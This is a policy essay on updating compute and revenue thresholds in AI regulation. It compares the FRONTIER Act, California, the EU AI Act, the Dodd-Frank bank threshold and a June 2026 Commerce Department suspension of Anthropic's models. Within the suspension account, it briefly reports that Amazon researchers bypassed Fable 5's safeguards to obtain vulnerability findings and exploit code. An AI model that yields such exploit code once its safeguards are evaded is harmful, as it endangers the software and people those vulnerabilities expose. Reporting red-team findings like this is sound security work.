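Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act bill in the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and nobody else, taking into account inflation, training costs and improvements in algorithms and hardware. Inflation is a reason to raise the revenue threshold slowly, while better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold quickly. But if better algorithms make a smaller model dangerous, Congress would have to lower the threshold itself. The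 bill also doesn't specify whether the Under Secretary could reverse a mistaken increase.

This restriction lets a small developer plan without worrying that an official will suddenly cover it, and it leaves the decision to regulate more companies to Congress. Arnold and Bernardo agree that fear of agency overreach is a major obstacle to update clauses, but they would address it by writing the purpose and limits of future changes into the law, which would still allow a reduction.

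An upward-only power invites lobbying from companies just above a threshold. A company with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over 36 months would no longer need an IVO if the Under Secretary raised the very large tier's revenue figure to $7 billion. A company that size can easily afford the fee, but it may want to keep outsiders away from its staff and records. A much larger competitor would stay covered, so it has a reason to oppose the increase. An efficient developer just below the compute threshold doesn't need to lobby, because the Under Secretary can't lower the threshold to cover it.

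The California Department of Technology can recommend raising or lowering the threshold but can't change it. It must consider input from industry, academics and the open-source community, and how early, simply and verifiably developers can tell whether a definition covers them. The stated aim is for "frontier model" to apply to models at the frontier of AI development, which favours raising the threshold as the leading developers use more compute. The FRONTIER Act focuses on catastrophic risk, which may favour lowering it, so the federal official could have a reason to lower the threshold but no power to do so.

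The California criteria would help an efficient developer below the 10^26 compute threshold resist a capability threshold, because nobody can know a model's test results before training it. A leading developer that wanted this competitor covered would have to argue for a lower compute threshold instead. California must also align its definitions with federal ones as far as its law's purposes allow, so a company just above the compute threshold could ask Congress for a higher one and then cite it in California. The department's privacy notice for the 2026 consultation lets it publish submissions with the submitters' names. If it does, a reviewer could compare the final recommendations with what each company requested.

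Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts using power that the Parliament and Council have given it. Either body can block the delegated act within three months, or six if it asks for more time. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or Council objects.

A developer that trains its models with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would gain most if the threshold rose to 10^26. The largest developers would stay covered, and some might prefer their smaller competitors to stay covered too. A leading developer could also press the Commission to designate one efficient competitor's model as posing systemic risk, without changing the threshold for everyone. A developer above the threshold can argue that its own model doesn't pose systemic risk. Both procedures correct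 mistakes faster than a new threshold would, but each results in a decision about a single company, so the Commission should publish its reasons.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) recommends that an agency review the coverage criteria every year with input from industry, academia, governments and civil society. It also recommends safeguards against excessive discretion, and suggests that a capability threshold may become necessary as dangerous models need less compute. A developer that uses a lot of compute for models with few dangerous abilities would favour that change, while one with a small but dangerous model would oppose it. Anthropic would probably be covered either way, since it describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could still gain if the change extended the rules to a competitor that uses less compute,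 or if the agency adopted tests that Anthropic already used.

### When Congress raised the line for banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act imposed stricter rules on American bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Supporters argued that the old threshold burdened medium-sized banks whose failure would not endanger the financial system. Congress let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, but in 2019 the Fed adopted lighter requirements for most of them.

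Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, had just over $50 billion in assets when the threshold changed. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked the Senate to raise the threshold in 2015, when the bank was still below it, and described the bank's business as low-risk. By the end of 2021 the bank had roughly quadrupled in size since 2018 and was still below $250 billion. It failed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day.

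The Federal Reserve's review, which its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, published that April, mainly blamed the bank's board and managers for failing to manage its risks. It also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's problems and been too slow to make it fix the ones they identified. But the review criticised the Fed's response to the 2018 law too, finding that lower standards and a less assertive approach had made supervision less effective. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, which might have led supervisors to act.

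The review concluded that the old rules would probably have made the bank more resilient, but not that they would have prevented its failure, so it would be wrong to claim that raising the threshold caused the collapse. The case is better evidence about who asks for a higher threshold and what can happen afterwards. A company that expects to cross a threshold has a strong reason to want it raised, and may look safe when it asks. The Fed could have kept stricter rules for the bank as it grew, so the damage, whatever its size, came partly from how officials used the discretion Congress had left them.

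An official considering a higher AI threshold should estimate which companies would become exempt immediately and which could later grow into the newly exempt range. The official could keep a lighter duty, such as incident reporting, for companies in that range.

### The June 2026 suspension

Without a published threshold, an official can decide case by case. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of security organisations. The Miami Herald reported, citing a person close to the company, that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

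On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence because a foreign military-intelligence service might obtain its product. Neither sets a capability level at which a model becomes too dangerous to offer.

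Both grounds are open to challenge. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreign persons everywhere. Commerce had also taken the view, in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, that remote access to software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's replies as a release of the technology behind it. On 23 June, a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order.

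In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

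The government gave a broader reason. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of distributing the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said that such letters, unlike licence applications, did not require review by other departments. Mayer Brown considers the concern about foreign intelligence services plausible, given what the models can reportedly do. But the public can't compare the government's evaluation of Fable 5 with any evaluation of its competitors.

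Four House members, including Obernolte, asked for that comparison in a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested all the models against one standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order.

Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the order for both models on 30 June. Public access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said this blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune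 (2026).

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick's final letter reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change". The letter set no criteria for doing so, promised no hearing and applied to no other developer.

For 18 days Anthropic's customers had a reason to switch to GPT-5.5, which stayed available. That doesn't show that anyone meant to help OpenAI, which soon faced its own restriction. After a government request, it at first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. With no published standard, outsiders can't judge whether the two companies were treated equally. Companies also have less reason to argue about a numerical threshold and more reason to cultivate the officials who decide, or to send them reports about a competitor's model. Amazon's interests are mixed because it has invested in Anthropic and also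 develops its own models.

The settlement could itself lead to specification tailoring. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for the severity of safeguard failures. It hopes that this scale and its commitments to the government will become the basis for industry-wide rules. Anyone who copied them into a rule would be adopting terms negotiated for one company's model, and OpenAI and Meta might have good reasons to want different terms.

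The best argument for discretion is that nobody can list every danger in advance, and a formal rule may take too long. But a government can act fast and still publish a general line. After the US restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and kept selling them there. The Commerce Department announced a new rule covering the modified chips in October 2023 and put it into effect less than a week later, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could similarly publish technical parameters for the AI models that concern it.

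Suppose the published standard had been that a public model must not write working exploit code for previously unknown vulnerabilities, even when a user bypasses its safeguards. Anthropic says the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it first reviewed were already known, so the demonstration alone would not have justified a suspension. With stronger evidence, the government could have tested GPT-5.5 the same way and suspended both models if both failed.

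### What an update clause has to settle

An update clause for a compute threshold might read:

> The Office shall review the threshold every year, and whenever an independent evaluator reports that a model below it could cause the harm this Act addresses. The Office may raise or lower the threshold by up to a factor of four in a year. It shall publish its evidence and the number of developers that would gain or lose duties. A reduction takes effect after 180 days. In an emergency, the Office may lower the threshold immediately for all developers, but the reduction lapses after 90 days unless the Office has confirmed it by the ordinary procedure.

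This clause allows changes in both directions because the threshold can become too high or too low. The factor of four is large enough to keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement, but it stops an official from covering hundreds of small companies at once. If the yearly improvement were tenfold, the Office would fall behind and have to ask the legislature for more authority. Repeated reductions can't work forever, though. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on training compute would become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. The clause should therefore also let the Office recommend a different measure.

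The evidence should include tests of models on both sides of the proposed line. Before lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25, for example, the Office could have an independent evaluator test the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. If the model can't help someone cause the harm in question, an estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year is not a good enough reason to cover it. A developer that wants its competitors covered will tend to cite the highest estimates, so the Office should not take its estimate of the rate of improvement from any covered company.

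Advance notice matters more when a threshold is lowered than when it is raised, because a newly covered developer needs time to write a safety framework and hire an auditor, while a company losing its duties needs little time to prepare. The FRONTIER Act gives its 180 days of notice to the companies that need it least, since the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds. Competitors and the public should still be able to comment before an increase becomes final.

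Even if the legislature allowed reductions in the threshold, a review every two years with 180 days' notice could leave almost two and a half years between one review and the effect of the next. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall about 15-fold in that time. A yearly review would shorten the delay. The Institute for Law & AI notes that agencies often treat periodic reviews as a formality, so the Office should have to publish its reasons for leaving a number unchanged, as the FRONTIER Act bill would require.

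Expiry dates suit emergency powers better than ordinary thresholds. If a threshold expired, the companies it covered could escape their duties by delaying its renewal. The previous threshold should therefore apply again when a change to it expires. An order against one company should lapse after a fixed period unless the government publishes the standard it applied and tests comparable models against it.
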